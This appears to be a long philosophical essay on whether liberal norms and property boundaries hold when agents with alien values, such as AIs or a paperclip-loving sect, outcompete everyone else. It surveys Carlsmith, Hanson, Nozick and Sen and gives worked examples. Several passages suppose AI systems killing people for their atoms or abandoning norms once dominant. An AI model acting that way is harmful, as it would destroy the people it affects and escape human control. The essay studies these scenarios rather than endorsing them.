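# Whether liberal norms and respect for boundaries can survive when agents with different values outcompete others

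## The question and where it comes from

Liberal norms, in the sense used in political philosophy rather than party politics, are rules that let people who want different things share a society. Each person controls a sphere (body, home, property) that others may enter only with consent. People trade by agreement, take their disputes to court and tolerate what their neighbours do in private. These rules don't require people to share aims, so a group whose aims seem pointless to everyone else could come to own nearly everything without breaking a rule, if it were better at earning, growing and organising. The question is whether liberal norms would survive that group's success and, if they did, whether everyone else should be content with the result.

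People who worry about agents with different values tend to conflate two fears, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished in *Being nicer than Clippy* (January 2024). The fear of aggression is that these agents will kill people, steal from them and overthrow their governments. The fear of displacement is that they will gain power and steer the future towards things the rest of us find worthless, which they might do without hurting anybody. Carlsmith was writing about artificial intelligence. Writers on that subject often group both fears under "the wrong values", which is reasonable because a machine with the right values would do neither thing. But either can happen without the other. Burglars mostly want the same money and comfort as the people they burgle, and plenty of people with very odd tastes never harm anyone.

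Carlsmith's essay lists ordinary hobbies, including Maria's stamp collecting. Suppose Maria breaks into the house next door and takes her neighbour's savings to buy more stamps. A liberal needs no opinion about stamps to see at once what is wrong. Maria crossed a boundary, the limit of a sphere that someone else controls. Her neighbour may resist her, and the police may arrest her.

Suppose instead that Maria is good at her job. When the couple next door want to move, she offers them a fair price and fills the empty house with stamp albums. Over thirty years she does the same with most of the street. The remaining neighbours may think this is a sad way to use a street, but every seller was willing. A liberal who wants to object has to object either to her collecting stamps, which would be intolerant, or to how much she owns, on which liberals have never agreed. Liberal governments do tax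 large fortunes and break up monopolies, but they don't usually consider what the owners spend their money on.

The street is a small case of lawful displacement, in which one group loses nearly all its share to another through steps that are all legal and consensual. Carlsmith's own, much larger case is a law-abiding human sect that ends up using most of the future's resources to make paperclips.

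### Terms

In this literature, an agent is anything that has goals and acts to achieve them. People are agents, and so perhaps are firms, states and some machines. An agent's values are the things it wants for their own sake, rather than as means to something else. They need not be moral. Two agents have different values if they would still want to shape the world differently after learning all the same facts.

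An axiology is a theory of how good whole states of the world are. Total utilitarianism, for example, includes the axiology that one world is better than another if the sum of everyone's well-being is higher. Value maximisation means choosing whatever makes the world as a whole score highest on some measure, which may be goodness or only the agent's own preferences. The measure covers the whole world, including Maria's living room, so a consistent maximiser will have a view about what should be in it.

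The stock example of such an agent is the paperclip maximiser, or "Clippy", an imaginary machine that wants only to turn matter into paperclips. It appears often in the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer best known for arguing that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. Paperclips stand in for anything we find worthless, and Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky chose something so meaningless partly to stop his audience from sympathising with the machine. In the usual story, both fears come true. The machine kills everyone to use the atoms in their bodies, then turns the galaxies into paperclips. Because the story combines the two, readers can miss that the killing and the paperclips are separate problems.

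Agents outcompete others when their share of resources, population or influence grows and the others' shares shrink. A group's share can shrink even as its wealth grows. If a group goes from owning half of an economy to owning a hundredth of an economy a thousand times larger, it has lost almost all of its share but is twenty times richer. Part of the dispute is whether that group should mind. It has more reason to mind when a good is in fixed supply, as land is, because a smaller share then always means less of it.

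### Three questions

Suppose a group with alien values is on course to outcompete everyone else and has so far behaved impeccably. How much the others should worry depends on three further questions.

A rising group has practical reasons to respect liberal norms while it needs customers, allies and the goodwill of courts it doesn't control, but those reasons weaken as its lead grows. The economist Robin Hanson expects legal and social incentives to restrain AIs much as they restrain people. Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024), replies that Hanson takes too much for granted, since it is unclear why those incentives would still bind agents that hold most of the hard power. If the winners would drop the norms, then the fear of displacement is a fear of delayed aggression, and Maria's neighbours were wrong to be calm.

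Can agents who follow liberal norms keep their share of resources? Some rivals will steal and deceive, and if that gives them an advantage, honest agents will lose ground. Other rivals may break no rules but put all their spare time and money into growth, while their competitors spend some of theirs on children, music and rest. If agents who are honest or who spend on things other than growth reliably lose, then anyone who cares about something besides winning must either become more like the winners or dwindle.

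Even if everyone followed liberal norms throughout, the outcome might still be unacceptable. In a footnote to the Clippy essay, Carlsmith imagines a world in which all the sentient agents (those capable of conscious experience, including pleasure and suffering) eventually die, lose their property or fall behind, through processes that are legal at every step. He thinks futures compatible with a minimal version of liberal norms could be bleak and even horrifying, so the norms alone may not secure even a minimally good future. Anyone who agrees with him has to say what they would do about it, and the obvious remedies involve using force against people who have done nothing wrong.

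Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. Hanson thinks that if agents get what they want through trade and a shared law, their neighbours shouldn't care much what they want. Carlsmith asks readers to assume that the law holds, and he still regards a universe of literal paperclips as a catastrophic waste. So even if they agreed about how the winners would behave, they would disagree about whether good behaviour is enough.

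### The main texts, in order

The modern discussion starts with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), which argued that unchecked competition could favour beings that lack much of what we care about, possibly including consciousness. It also argued that preventing this might require a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the top level.

Hanson approached the subject from economics and was much less alarmed. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he advised people to choose future robots roughly as they would choose a country to retire to, by asking whether the inhabitants respect property and keep the peace. In *Seek Peace, Not Values* (2010), he applied this reasoning to a warning from the philosopher David Chalmers that a powerful AI could be disastrous for us even if it were merely neutral about some of the things we value. Hanson replied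 that we should treat robots like generic foreigners, with caution but also with an expectation of gains from trade. He argued that obsessing over how far robots' values differ from ours distracts people from worrying effectively, and later added a note that he was not claiming values make no difference.

The blogger Scott Alexander published two essays in 2014 that are hard to reconcile. *In Favor of Niceness, Community, and Civilization*, from February, defended liberal norms as a source of strength, arguing that communities whose members play by the rules attract more members and grow. *Meditations on Moloch*, from July, described "multipolar traps", competitions in which anyone can gain ground by sacrificing some other value, so that those who refuse fall behind and the value disappears. Alexander hoped for an entity that would optimise for human values and end the competition. Both mechanisms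 occur in practice, since tolerant countries have often drawn talent away from intolerant ones, and firms do cut corners because their rivals have. We can't tell from either mechanism alone which would be stronger when the competitors are very unlike one another, the case at issue here.

Carlsmith's contribution began as a reading of Hanson. In January 2024 he started publishing a series of essays called *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can). In one of them, he reconstructs Hanson's charge that people who worry about AI are "othering" the machines. On his reconstruction, these people fear future AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to be more likely to murder and steal, and to have values that would leave the future worthless. Hanson denies both claims, so he attributes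 the extra fear to partiality towards one's own group. In the Clippy essay, Carlsmith then asked what liberals should say about each claim separately. His 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, addressed the competition itself. He argues that the best strategy for making the world good is unlikely to be the best strategy for gaining power, so agents who aim only at power may have an advantage.

### Why AI made an old problem pressing

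Plural societies have always contained groups that grew faster or got richer than their neighbours. On a common account, European toleration began as a truce between churches that had failed to defeat one another. Carlsmith similarly observes that the practical benefits of liberal norms often come from letting agents with different values, but broadly comparable power, live together without fighting. Yudkowsky pictures a future in which either the AIs or, by some miracle, humans have all the power, and so don't need a truce. Carlsmith is less sure. He thinks there may well be crucial stages on the way when neither side can ignore the other, and he would like people to use them to set up arrangements that AIs have some incentive to join.

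AI might also widen the range of values. Human groups have fought over doctrine for centuries while wanting much the same food, company and safety for their children. People disagree about whether AIs would differ from us more than these groups differ from each other. Hanson expects designers and markets to shape AIs to fit human-sized jobs, so he thinks AIs will think and act roughly as humans do. Carlsmith calls this part of the case under-argued. He points out that an agent can learn to do a job well without coming to care about what its colleagues care about, and I think most readers will see this gap.

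Whatever their values turn out to be, AI systems could outgrow their rivals much faster than any human group has. A sect or nation grows over generations, whereas a computer program can be copied in minutes. The resources at stake may also be unusually large. Carlsmith cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that roughly twenty billion galaxies are within reach. Nobody owns them now, so a group that was well ahead when settling them became possible could take most of them without robbing anyone.

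The problem is not specific to machines. Carlsmith suggests replacing the AIs in the story with conscious humans whose values differ just as much, to check that the conflict remains. Hanson goes further and argues that the human future has the same problem even without AI. He says human values have changed enormously, mostly through competition, accident and economic change rather than through people reasoning their way to better views. If that continues, our distant descendants may want things as alien to us as paperclips. He adds that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't force their values on us, and suggests that we not force ours on whoever comes after us.

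Carlsmith finds this uncomfortable but doesn't accept the test, because almost any creature is glad of the process that gave it its values. Beings devoted to maximising suffering would be glad that we had left them alone to develop, and that is no reason for us to do so. He thinks the better test, at least to begin with, is whether the Greeks themselves would approve of us on reflection. If someone could have talked Aristotle out of defending slavery, then locking it in would have been a mistake by his own standards. But this defence of letting go works only where the earlier people would come to endorse the later values, and Hanson claims that reason has had little to do with the change.

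## Niceness, boundaries and tolerance compared with maximising value

Total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of well-being, have supported causes such as prison reform and kinder treatment of animals. Carlsmith asks what a consistent total utilitarian would do with almost unlimited power.

Human bodies are inefficient at producing well-being. They need food and heating, they sleep for a third of their lives, and even happy people are bored for much of the week. The same matter, rebuilt into computers that ran nothing except intense pleasure, would produce far more well-being by a utilitarian's count. Writers call such matter hedonium. A total utilitarian who could make it would have a reason to do what the paperclip maximiser does in Yudkowsky's story, which is to take living people apart for their atoms without bearing them any ill will.

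Maximising something nobler than pleasure doesn't avoid the problem. Even if the measure also counts friendship, beauty and understanding, some arrangement of matter will score highest, and it is very unlikely to be the current one. Philosophers have long made a similar objection to negative utilitarians, who want only to minimise suffering and could do so by painlessly ending all life. Carlsmith argues that classical utilitarianism has the same problem.

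Many utilitarians advise keeping ordinary moral rules even when breaking one looks better. They argue that mass killing would destroy trust, that our estimates of well-being are unreliable, and that anyone who becomes convinced that they ought to kill everybody has probably made a mistake. This advice is sensible for people because their knowledge is limited and they need one another. An agent that knew far more and needed nobody would have less reason to follow it, even though we would most want such an agent to be bound by the rules.

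A common compromise is a threshold constraint, which forbids a kind of act unless the stakes pass some fixed level. In the standard example, a runaway trolley will kill several people unless you push a large man off a footbridge into its path. A utilitarian would push him to save two people, while someone with a threshold constraint would refuse even to save fifty, but would do it to save, say, a million.

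In a footnote, Carlsmith points out that this compromise also fails against hedonium. If each killing must secure at least a million lives, killing all eight billion people now alive would require a gain of 8 × 10¹⁵ lives. If each of Ord's twenty billion reachable galaxies has a hundred billion stars, and one star in a thousand can support ten billion people, the total is 2 × 10²⁸ lives. These inputs are invented, but they leave a lot of room for error. The constraint would permit the killing if leaving existing people alone reduced that total by just a trillionth, and eight billion people who wanted a say in how the galaxies were used could easily deprive a hedonium builder of that much.

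Raising the threshold only postpones the problem, since a large enough universe will exceed any fixed number. Abolishing it would forbid breaking into a boathouse even to save a continent. Restricting what counts towards the threshold seems more promising. When people allow exceptions for emergencies, they are usually thinking of deaths or injuries that someone could prevent, and leaving a distant galaxy empty doesn't kill or injure anyone. If only harm to existing people counts, empty galaxies don't count towards the threshold. A total utilitarian will object that a happy life that never starts is as great a loss as one cut short, but anyone who accepts constraints already denies that only the total matters. The restriction works less well against someone who expects the galaxies to fill with suffering unless they seize control, because then the harm to be prevented would also be astronomically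 large.

### Giving weight to what others want

In an interview, Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine waking up inside a computer run by aliens who think extremely slowly and want their society to be very different from the one he would choose. Fridman could easily outmanoeuvre them. Yudkowsky accepted that Fridman, being nice, wouldn't simply slaughter them all while escaping, and Fridman eventually agreed.

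For Carlsmith, this niceness means giving the preferences of others some weight for their own sake. The aliens don't want to die, and that by itself is a reason not to kill them, even for someone who thinks their society is a waste of a planet. Someone who cared only about the right arrangement of matter would lack this reason, and would favour killing the aliens to free their atoms for something better. Yudkowsky believes AIs won't have this trait by default. Carlsmith leaves that open, because he wants to know what the trait would commit us to.

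Niceness in this sense differs from a side constraint. Let V be how good an outcome is by the agent's own values, and let P be how well it satisfies everyone else's preferences. A value maximiser that cares only about its own values picks the option with the highest V. A nice agent picks the option with the highest V + wP, where w is positive. An agent with side constraints first rules out every option that crosses someone's boundary without consent, then picks the remaining option with the highest V.

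Suppose a developer wants to demolish a cottage whose owner won't sell. The owner would lose 100 units of value, and the developer gives the owner's preferences a weight of one half, so the loss counts for 50. If the new building is worth 40 to the developer, the cottage stays. If the building is worth 60, a developer who is merely nice will bulldoze the cottage, with regret. For any fixed weight, some project is valuable enough to outweigh the owner's loss. A developer with a side constraint may offer more money but has to leave the cottage standing if the owner still refuses, whatever the building is worth.

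Respecting people's boundaries doesn't require helping them. Suppose the owner's roof is leaking, and the developer could fix it by giving up 1 unit of V. The repair would be worth 10 to the owner. A nice developer, who gives the owner's benefit half weight, fixes the roof because half of 10 is more than 1. A developer who only respects boundaries may leave it leaking. Carlsmith thinks we shouldn't kill, enslave or oppress agents with different values, and that we should also help them, on their own terms, when doing so takes little from us.

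Preference utilitarianism is the view that we should give other people's preferences all the weight and have no aims of our own. Carlsmith thinks it fails in the cases of possible people, paperclip maximisers and, above all, sadists. One might be led to it by the thought that giving those preferences some weight is good, and it obviously appeals to anyone who worries about imposing their will on the world.

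Possible people can have preferences about a world they never enter. Someone who might have existed would perhaps have wanted forests on Mars. If we include such preferences when we add up what everyone wants, then for every possible agent who wants something there is another who wants the opposite, and it's hard to see how we could use the total to choose between outcomes. But if we count only existing agents, anyone can shift the total by manufacturing more of them.

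Preference utilitarianism has trouble with large numbers of paperclip maximisers. If enough of them lived in distant galaxies, a preference utilitarian on Earth would have to close the hospitals and make paperclips, even though the maximisers would never find out. Sadists are a worse problem. If enough of them, scattered across the universe, wanted somebody to suffer in a patch of desert they would never see, their preferences would outweigh those of the person in the desert. A preference utilitarian could refuse to count cruel preferences, but would then be judging preferences by some other standard, which the theory was meant to avoid.

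None of this is an argument against giving other people's preferences some weight. A nice agent can make a few paperclips for a lonely paperclip maximiser and do nothing for the sadists, because it isn't committed to being neutral between them.

### Respecting a right and preventing its violation

The modern idea of a side constraint comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The book's main conclusion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, is that a legitimate state does no more than protect life, liberty, property and contract. But one can accept Nozick's account of how rights work without accepting that conclusion.

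Suppose a mob will kill several innocent people unless a sheriff executes a man he knows to be innocent. If protecting rights were a goal, the sheriff should minimise violations, so he should execute the man. Nozick thinks rights limit what the sheriff himself may do. Lecture notes from Pomona College explain that, on this view, the sheriff may save the mob's victims if he can do so without violating anyone's rights, but he may not kill the innocent man to save them. Since he has no duty to save them that way, his duties don't conflict.

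The University of Virginia's *Nozick on Rights* (2019) points out that someone bound by a constraint shouldn't break it today even to avoid breaking it many times later. It then asks students why, if we care about a constraint, we don't care how often people violate it.

Nozick starts from the fact that people lead separate lives. When a sheriff hangs one man to save five, the hanged man only loses, and there is no larger person made up of all six who gains overall. Essential Scholars (2022) traces Nozick's constraints to the human capacity to shape a life according to an overall plan, which he thinks makes a life meaningful. Using someone as a tool for other people's plans ignores the plan they have for their own life.

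This explains why it matters whether the sheriff uses the man, but it doesn't show that nothing could ever justify doing so. A critic in *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) accuses Nozick of an illicit slide from "to some extent" to "entirely". The separateness of persons gives us a reason to resist trading one person's life for others', but we need a further argument to conclude that we must always refuse. Nozick mostly set aside the question of what to do in a catastrophe. His account therefore doesn't remove the difficulty about thresholds, because anyone who allows exceptions still has to say how high the stakes must be.

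The difference between a constraint and a goal becomes more important as agents become more powerful. An agent whose goal was to minimise boundary violations would have a reason to watch every home and lock up anyone likely to steal. Tailcalled, a commenter on Carlsmith's essay, argues that such a "boundary-maximizer" AI would also encourage people to describe whatever they wanted as a violation so that it would help them. That is a good reason not to build one, but it doesn't count against side constraints, because an agent that only has to stay out of other people's homes has no reason to patrol them.

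Side constraints also allow people to defend themselves. If five people break into your house to kill you, Carlsmith notes, you may kill all five if you have no other way to survive. But you may not drive over five people in the road, even if you are dying and that is the only way to reach hospital in time. Five people die and you live in both cases, but only the people in the house crossed a boundary. An agent that only added up everyone's preferences, without considering who attacked whom, would have to treat the cases alike.

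### Whether boundaries are clear enough to use

All this assumes that we can tell where one person's sphere ends and another's begins, which Tailcalled doubts. A new block of flats takes sunlight from the houses next door, and neighbours cite that loss when they try to block construction. They have a point, since every building affects the ones around it. But if each neighbour could veto any loss of light, nobody could build dense housing. This leaves unclear whether the boundary protects the owner who wants to build or the neighbour who wants the sun.

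Carlsmith concedes that he doesn't know exactly when something becomes someone's, or whether wild animals have a right to their territory. It may be wrong to seize a rich paperclip maker's factory because you'd prefer to make something else there, but he is unsure whether a government may tax rich paperclip makers to help a large population of poor agents who want staples. A liberal could support or oppose such a tax, depending on what they think makes property legitimate.

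The objection shows that people have to settle many boundaries by convention. Planning law is one way of dividing up sunlight, and a town could divide it differently without anyone becoming an aggressor. Property is similar, since few people think a tax is theft merely because a different rate was possible. But that doesn't make every boundary arbitrary. Whatever a town decides about shadows, its residents know they may not kill a neighbour and take his house. Another commenter, xpym, adds that liberalism is the best method anyone has found for dealing with conflicting values short of war, so a critic who thinks it too vague should offer a better one. Tailcalled suggests negotiating until each side gets as much as possible of what it wants, but that would require some agreement about what each side starts with, and such an agreement would itself set boundaries.

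The vagueness is a bigger problem when the other party is looking for loopholes. Tailcalled compares boundaries to other rules that work by blocking things. If one route is blocked, a capable agent that still wants to get past will take the nearest open one. Human neighbours usually share enough background to know what a fence is for, but an agent that sees the fence only as an obstacle could stay on its own side and still poison the neighbour's well. This is a reason to want niceness as well as constraints, because an agent that gives some weight to its neighbour's preferences has a reason not to look for loopholes.

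### Preferences about other people's lives

Liberals can easily accommodate people's preferences about their own homes, but have more difficulty with meddling preferences, which concern what others do within their own spheres. In Carlsmith's examples, Alicia listens to noise music and Jim watches bad television while drunk, and their neighbours may wish they had better taste.

Most axiologies imply many such wishes. An axiology that counts everyone's welfare, for example, implies that Jim's evening would have gone better with Mozart. An axiology could rank worlds only by whether people respect boundaries and ignore what happens inside them, but Carlsmith observes that hardly anyone holds one like that.

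Perhaps a society could give meddling preferences a little influence while still leaving each person in charge of something. The economist Amartya Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that even this is sometimes impossible. He considered rules that turn individual preferences into a social ranking of outcomes. The rule has to work for any preferences people might have, and it has to avoid circles, so that some option always comes out with nothing above it. Sen then added two conditions that look very weak:

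- **The Pareto principle:** if everyone prefers one outcome to another, society ranks it higher.
- **Minimal liberalism:** at least two people each have a say over at least one pair of outcomes. Whichever of the pair that person prefers, society ranks higher. The idea is that the two outcomes differ only in some private matter, such as what that person reads in bed.

No rule can meet all these requirements. Sen showed this with an example of two men, one a prude and the other lewd, and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Either the prude reads the book, the lewd man reads it, or nobody does.

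| | The prude's ranking | The lewd man's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Nobody reads | The prude reads |
| Middle | The prude reads | The lewd man reads |
| Worst | The lewd man reads | Nobody reads |

The prude would rather suffer the book himself than let it do further damage to the lewd man. The lewd man would enjoy it, but he would enjoy the prude's discomfort more. The contradiction then takes three steps:

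- "Nobody reads" and "the prude reads" differ only in what the prude does. He would rather not read, so by minimal liberalism society ranks "nobody reads" above "the prude reads".
- "The lewd man reads" and "nobody reads" differ only in what the lewd man does. He would rather read, so society ranks "the lewd man reads" above "nobody reads".
- Both men prefer "the prude reads" to "the lewd man reads", so by the Pareto principle society ranks it higher.

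The combined ranking puts "the prude reads" above "the lewd man reads", "the lewd man reads" above "nobody reads", and "nobody reads" above "the prude reads". Whichever option society picks, it ranks another one higher.

The result doesn't depend on there being only three outcomes. Suppose Ann decides how outcomes w and x are ranked, and Bob decides how y and z are ranked. Ann's own ranking, from best to worst, is z, w, x, y, and Bob's is x, y, z, w. Ann therefore puts w above x, Bob puts y above z, and both prefer x to y and z to w. This produces a cycle in which w is above x, x above y, y above z, and z above w. The University of Amsterdam's *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (2009) includes a proof of a stronger version, in which each person can decide in only one direction. In the book example, it is enough that the prude may refuse to read the book and the lewd man may choose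 to read it.

A value maximiser scores every outcome, and scores can't form a cycle. So if its scores follow unanimous preferences, whatever those preferences are, it must violate minimal liberalism in some cases. The proof doesn't assume that the maximiser is cruel or wants paperclips.

### Ways out of Sen's result

In Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009), the two men agree that the prude will read the book. People can waive their rights, so on this view nothing illiberal has happened. But once the prude has the book, he would rather leave it shut, and the lewd man would rather have it back. Enforcing the agreement requires someone to check what the prude reads in private.

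Another possibility is to ignore meddling preferences when checking for unanimity. If each man considered only his own reading, the prude would prefer not to read and the lewd man would prefer to. Both would then favour "the lewd man reads", and the circle would disappear. But someone has to decide which preferences to ignore. A wish that the neighbours would stop beating their children is also about what other people do at home, and few liberals would ignore it.

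"Rights do not determine a social ordering," Nozick wrote, in a passage that the economist Mezzetti quotes. Instead, they fix some features of the world, and society chooses among the possibilities that remain. The prude leaves the book alone, the lewd man reads it, and there is nothing left to rank. This avoids the contradiction, but both men would have preferred the prude to read the book, so respecting their rights leaves each with an outcome he likes less. Nozick is willing to accept that, though a utilitarian will find it harder.

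The economist Kenneth Arrow had earlier proved, in his General Impossibility Theorem, that no rule for turning individual rankings into a social one can meet a handful of reasonable-looking conditions. Ng, in *The Possibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1971), wrote that Arrow's theorem holds because such rules use only the order of people's preferences, and that information about their strength could solve the paradox of social choice. If we can compare strengths between people, we can try this remedy on Sen's two men by adding up their preferences. Suppose the prude gives "nobody reads" 10 points, "the prude reads" 6 and "the lewd man reads" 0. The lewd man gives "the prude reads" 10, "the lewd man reads" 6 and "nobody reads" 0. The totals are 16 for the prude reading, 10 for nobody reading and 6 for the lewd man reading. This ranking has no circle, but it drops minimal liberalism. The top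 option has the prude reading a book he would rather not open, although that choice was supposed to be his. The totals also put "nobody reads" above "the lewd man reads", which overrides the lewd man's right to choose to read.

Economists and philosophers argued about these proposals for decades. *The Impossibility of a Paretian (Il)liberal* (2023) covers two of the main debates, the later one in 1996. Mapping Ignorance reports that the philosopher Hun Chung has proved the conflict can arise even in a theory of rights that allows for people who understand the same events differently. Some had hoped that such a theory would ease the conflict.

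### Whether utility already includes freedom

Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on Carlsmith's essay, thinks it is a mistake to contrast utilitarianism with liberalism. People value being left alone in their own homes, he argues, so any full account of utility includes that preference. He adds that people are the best judges of what they enjoy, and that their opinions should matter most in their own back yards, where they spend the most time. A competent utilitarian would therefore let Maria collect stamps, because stopping her would lower total utility.

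This is a fair defence of utilitarians against the charge that they'd want to reorganise everyone's hobbies. But it doesn't protect Maria as a right would, because her freedom is only one item in a sum, and if enough people disliked stamps intensely enough, their dislike would outweigh it. Adding up the strength of preferences went against the prude in the same way. The defence is even weaker against replacement. If what matters is the total amount of freedom that people enjoy, an agent could increase it by killing Maria and using her atoms to make several smaller beings who each enjoy their freedom more.

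A utilitarian could reply that no amount of pleasure outweighs freedom. That would stop the hedonium builder from trading Maria's freedom for pleasure, but not from trading it for someone else's freedom, so the sheriff would still hang one man to prevent several murders. To rule that out, the utilitarian would have to tell each agent not to violate anyone's freedom, whatever the effect on the total, and that would mean accepting side constraints.

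A more modest version of the defence works better. In the spirit of John Stuart Mill, one can use utility to choose a code of rights and then require everyone to follow it, even in cases where breaking it would do more good. In a society of human beings, who are ignorant, biased and roughly equal in strength, the best code would probably include most of the rights liberals care about. It is less clear whether the best code for a society with one overwhelmingly powerful member would still protect the others.

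### Harm behind closed doors

Liberals don't tolerate everything that happens in private. Nobody may torture a child, even in their own home. Carlsmith argues that intervening in such cases usually protects another boundary inside the first. The parents control the house, but the child is a separate person, whom the police protect by breaking in. He says the same about intervening to stop genocide within a state's borders.

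Tailcalled finds this too quick, because adults also tell children what to eat, send them to school and have them vaccinated, often against their will. If only boundaries mattered, vaccination would look a lot like assault. In practice we tell them apart by asking what harms the child, and people argue bitterly about that. Tailcalled is right that consent can't distinguish the two. A better account is that parents look after a child's boundary until the child can do so, and have to use that authority for the child's benefit. This requires some view of what is good for children, so liberals can't claim to be neutral about everything. Carlsmith accepts that liberalism takes a stand and that people will have to rely on particular human values to decide where to set boundaries.

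Software may soon make private harm much harder to find. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also commented on the essay, expects that people will eventually be able to run sentient minds on a home computer. It seems clear that owning the computer would no more entitle someone to torture a mind running on it than owning a house entitles them to torture a lodger. But while teachers and neighbours may notice a child's bruises, the only outward sign of abuse on a computer might be an electricity bill. A society that was serious about preventing such abuse might have to inspect private computers, and liberals have good reasons to dislike governments that do that.

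Such minds would also be easy to create in large numbers. Tailcalled imagines someone making endless copies of the simplest entity whose boundaries count. How much this matters depends on what their boundaries entitle them to. A rule against torture places very little burden on their neighbours, however many such minds there are. But each new claimant to votes or land leaves less for everyone else, and even a right to keep running would require someone to supply electricity. So it may be possible to protect every such mind from cruelty while being much more careful about what else its creator can claim on its behalf.

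Yudkowsky's story *Three Worlds Collide* puts the problem of the child on a larger scale. Humans meet an alien species that eats its own children, who are conscious and suffer. The humans decide to intervene by force, but look for ways to save the children while preserving as much of the aliens' culture as they can. Tailcalled points out that the two species could have kept the peace if each had cared only about its own young. That would prevent a war, but it would treat children as part of their parents' sphere, and the reason for forcing the door of a human house was that children are not part of that sphere.

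Carlsmith thinks it matters that Yudkowsky chose these aliens rather than a species that wasted its resources. When Yudkowsky tried to persuade Fridman to take over the slow aliens' world, he also appealed to war and to the aliens' version of factory farming. Intervention is attractive in these examples because there are victims. The examples don't show that a visitor may take over a society merely because he would run it better.

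To test that, Carlsmith considers a case with no victims. Suppose Fridman wakes up in a civilisation of peaceful paperclip makers. Nobody there suffers, though nobody is very happy either, and they spend everything they have on paperclips. Fridman could take control and convert the factories to something he considers worthwhile. A value maximiser with his tastes would do it. A visitor who was merely nice might do it too, if he thought the gain outweighed what the inhabitants wanted. Carlsmith thinks Fridman should probably leave them mostly alone, even though he likes fun far more than paperclips.

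Leaving the planet to the paperclip makers is a terrible waste by most theories of value. But they could say the same about leaving Earth to us, since almost nobody here makes paperclips, and we would want a stronger visitor from their civilisation to leave us in charge. Fridman doesn't have to stay and help make paperclips. Carlsmith suggests he might escape to another planet, where he could build whatever he liked if nobody already lived there.

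## When a law-abiding group comes to own most of the future

The peaceful paperclip makers in Fridman's case had a planet to themselves. In another thought experiment, Carlsmith imagines a human sect with the same taste that appears in the 1960s, in a society otherwise like our own. Its members mainly want to spend their money on paperclips. They are kind and cooperative, and they obey the law meticulously. Passers-by can see neat stacks of boxes in their gardens and garages, and sometimes through the living-room window. The richer members own warehouses. At this stage, a liberal would see them as one more group with a hobby and leave them alone.

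Then the sect prospers. Its members are smarter, more productive and better organised than almost everyone else. Each deal they make is voluntary, informed and good for both sides, and their work leaves people in general richer, healthier and happier than they would otherwise be. But the sect's population grows unusually fast, and it owns more and more of the capital. It also gains influence over politics and public opinion, more honestly than many of its rivals do. Analysts expect it to be more powerful within a few decades than all other groups combined. Technology is advancing so fast that a group that dominates then will have enormous influence over humanity's future.

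Carlsmith stipulates that we somehow know the sect will keep respecting the law after it has won, though real winners might not. Nobody dies, and nobody hides slavery or suffering in the paperclip piles. Everyone else keeps a secure home, extremely ample by today's standards, where they can pursue whatever they like. But most of the future's resources still become paperclips. He stresses that he isn't predicting that AIs with the wrong values would behave this well. Because the sect's members are human, they presumably enjoy their paperclips, so the case leaves out the further problem of winners who feel nothing.

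### Richer with a smaller share

Carlsmith gives no growth rates, but some invented ones make the process easier to follow. Suppose the sect starts with 1% of all wealth. Its wealth grows by 5% a year and everyone else's by 2%. The two sides are equal after t years, when

0.01 × 1.05ᵗ = 0.99 × 1.02ᵗ

Rearranging gives (1.05/1.02)ᵗ = 99, so t = ln 99 / ln(1.05/1.02), or about 158 years. By then everyone else's wealth has grown by a factor of 1.02¹⁵⁸, which is about 23.

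| Years | Sect's share of wealth | Others' wealth compared with the start | Others' land compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 | 100% |
| 50 | 4% | 2.7 times | 97% |
| 100 | 15% | 7.2 times | 85% |
| 158 | 50% | 23 times | 51% |
| 200 | 77% | 52 times | 23% |
| 317 | 99% | 530 times | 1% |

The last column assumes that everyone spends the same fraction of their wealth on land, so each side's share of the land matches its share of the wealth. In year 158 the others are 23 times richer, but total wealth is about 45 times what it was and the amount of land is unchanged, so they can afford about half as much land as before.

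In year 100 the sect has less than a sixth of the wealth, and everyone else is seven times richer than at the start. A politician who wanted to stop the sect then would struggle to explain what harm it had done. Yet only 58 years later, the sect owns half of all wealth.

The gain also depends on how many people share it. If the others' population grew by 1% a year, each of them would be nearly five times as rich in year 158, rather than 23 times. Speed matters even more, because a fast displacement leaves people little time to get rich while it happens. If the sect's wealth grew by 30% a year instead of 5%, it would reach half of the total in about 19 years, and the others would be less than 50% richer by then.

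### The argument that nobody is wronged

Suppose someone in year 158 complains that the sect has taken over. A defender of the sect can answer with four premises:

1. Everyone's first holdings were just.
2. Every transfer since then was just, because people made it freely and knew what they were doing.
3. Just steps from a just starting point lead to a just result.
4. Nobody may use force to prevent a just result merely because the winners have poor values.

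If all four are true, the complaint fails. The first three follow the theory of property in Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which holds that whether you are entitled to something depends on how you got it.

His best-known example supports the premise about just steps. It starts from whatever distribution of income the reader considers just, perhaps an equal one. A million basketball fans then each pay 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain play, which makes him $250,000 richer and breaks the original pattern. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, anyone who calls the new distribution unjust has to say how injustice got in when the starting point and every payment were just. They also have to explain what it meant to give the fans a just share if the fans couldn't spend it on basketball. Keeping the pattern would require constant interference with harmless choices.

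A table of who owns what also leaves out things that matter. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, the distribution with the highest total income arises because one of three people has enslaved another and pays the third to be the overseer. The shares in the table above would be the same if the sect had conquered everybody, and the sect's defender can reasonably insist that it didn't.

So an objector has to find a false premise. Pointing to the sect's 50% share, or even its 99% share, isn't enough.

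### Claiming what nobody owns

Much of today's property was first acquired through conquest or theft. Nozick's theory requires correcting such wrongs, but the sect got its wealth by trading with the rest of us, so any flaws in its title mostly come from flaws in ours. Unowned things, which include nearly the whole universe, are a harder case. Settling distant galaxies takes nothing from anyone, but the sect still needs some way to become their rightful owner.

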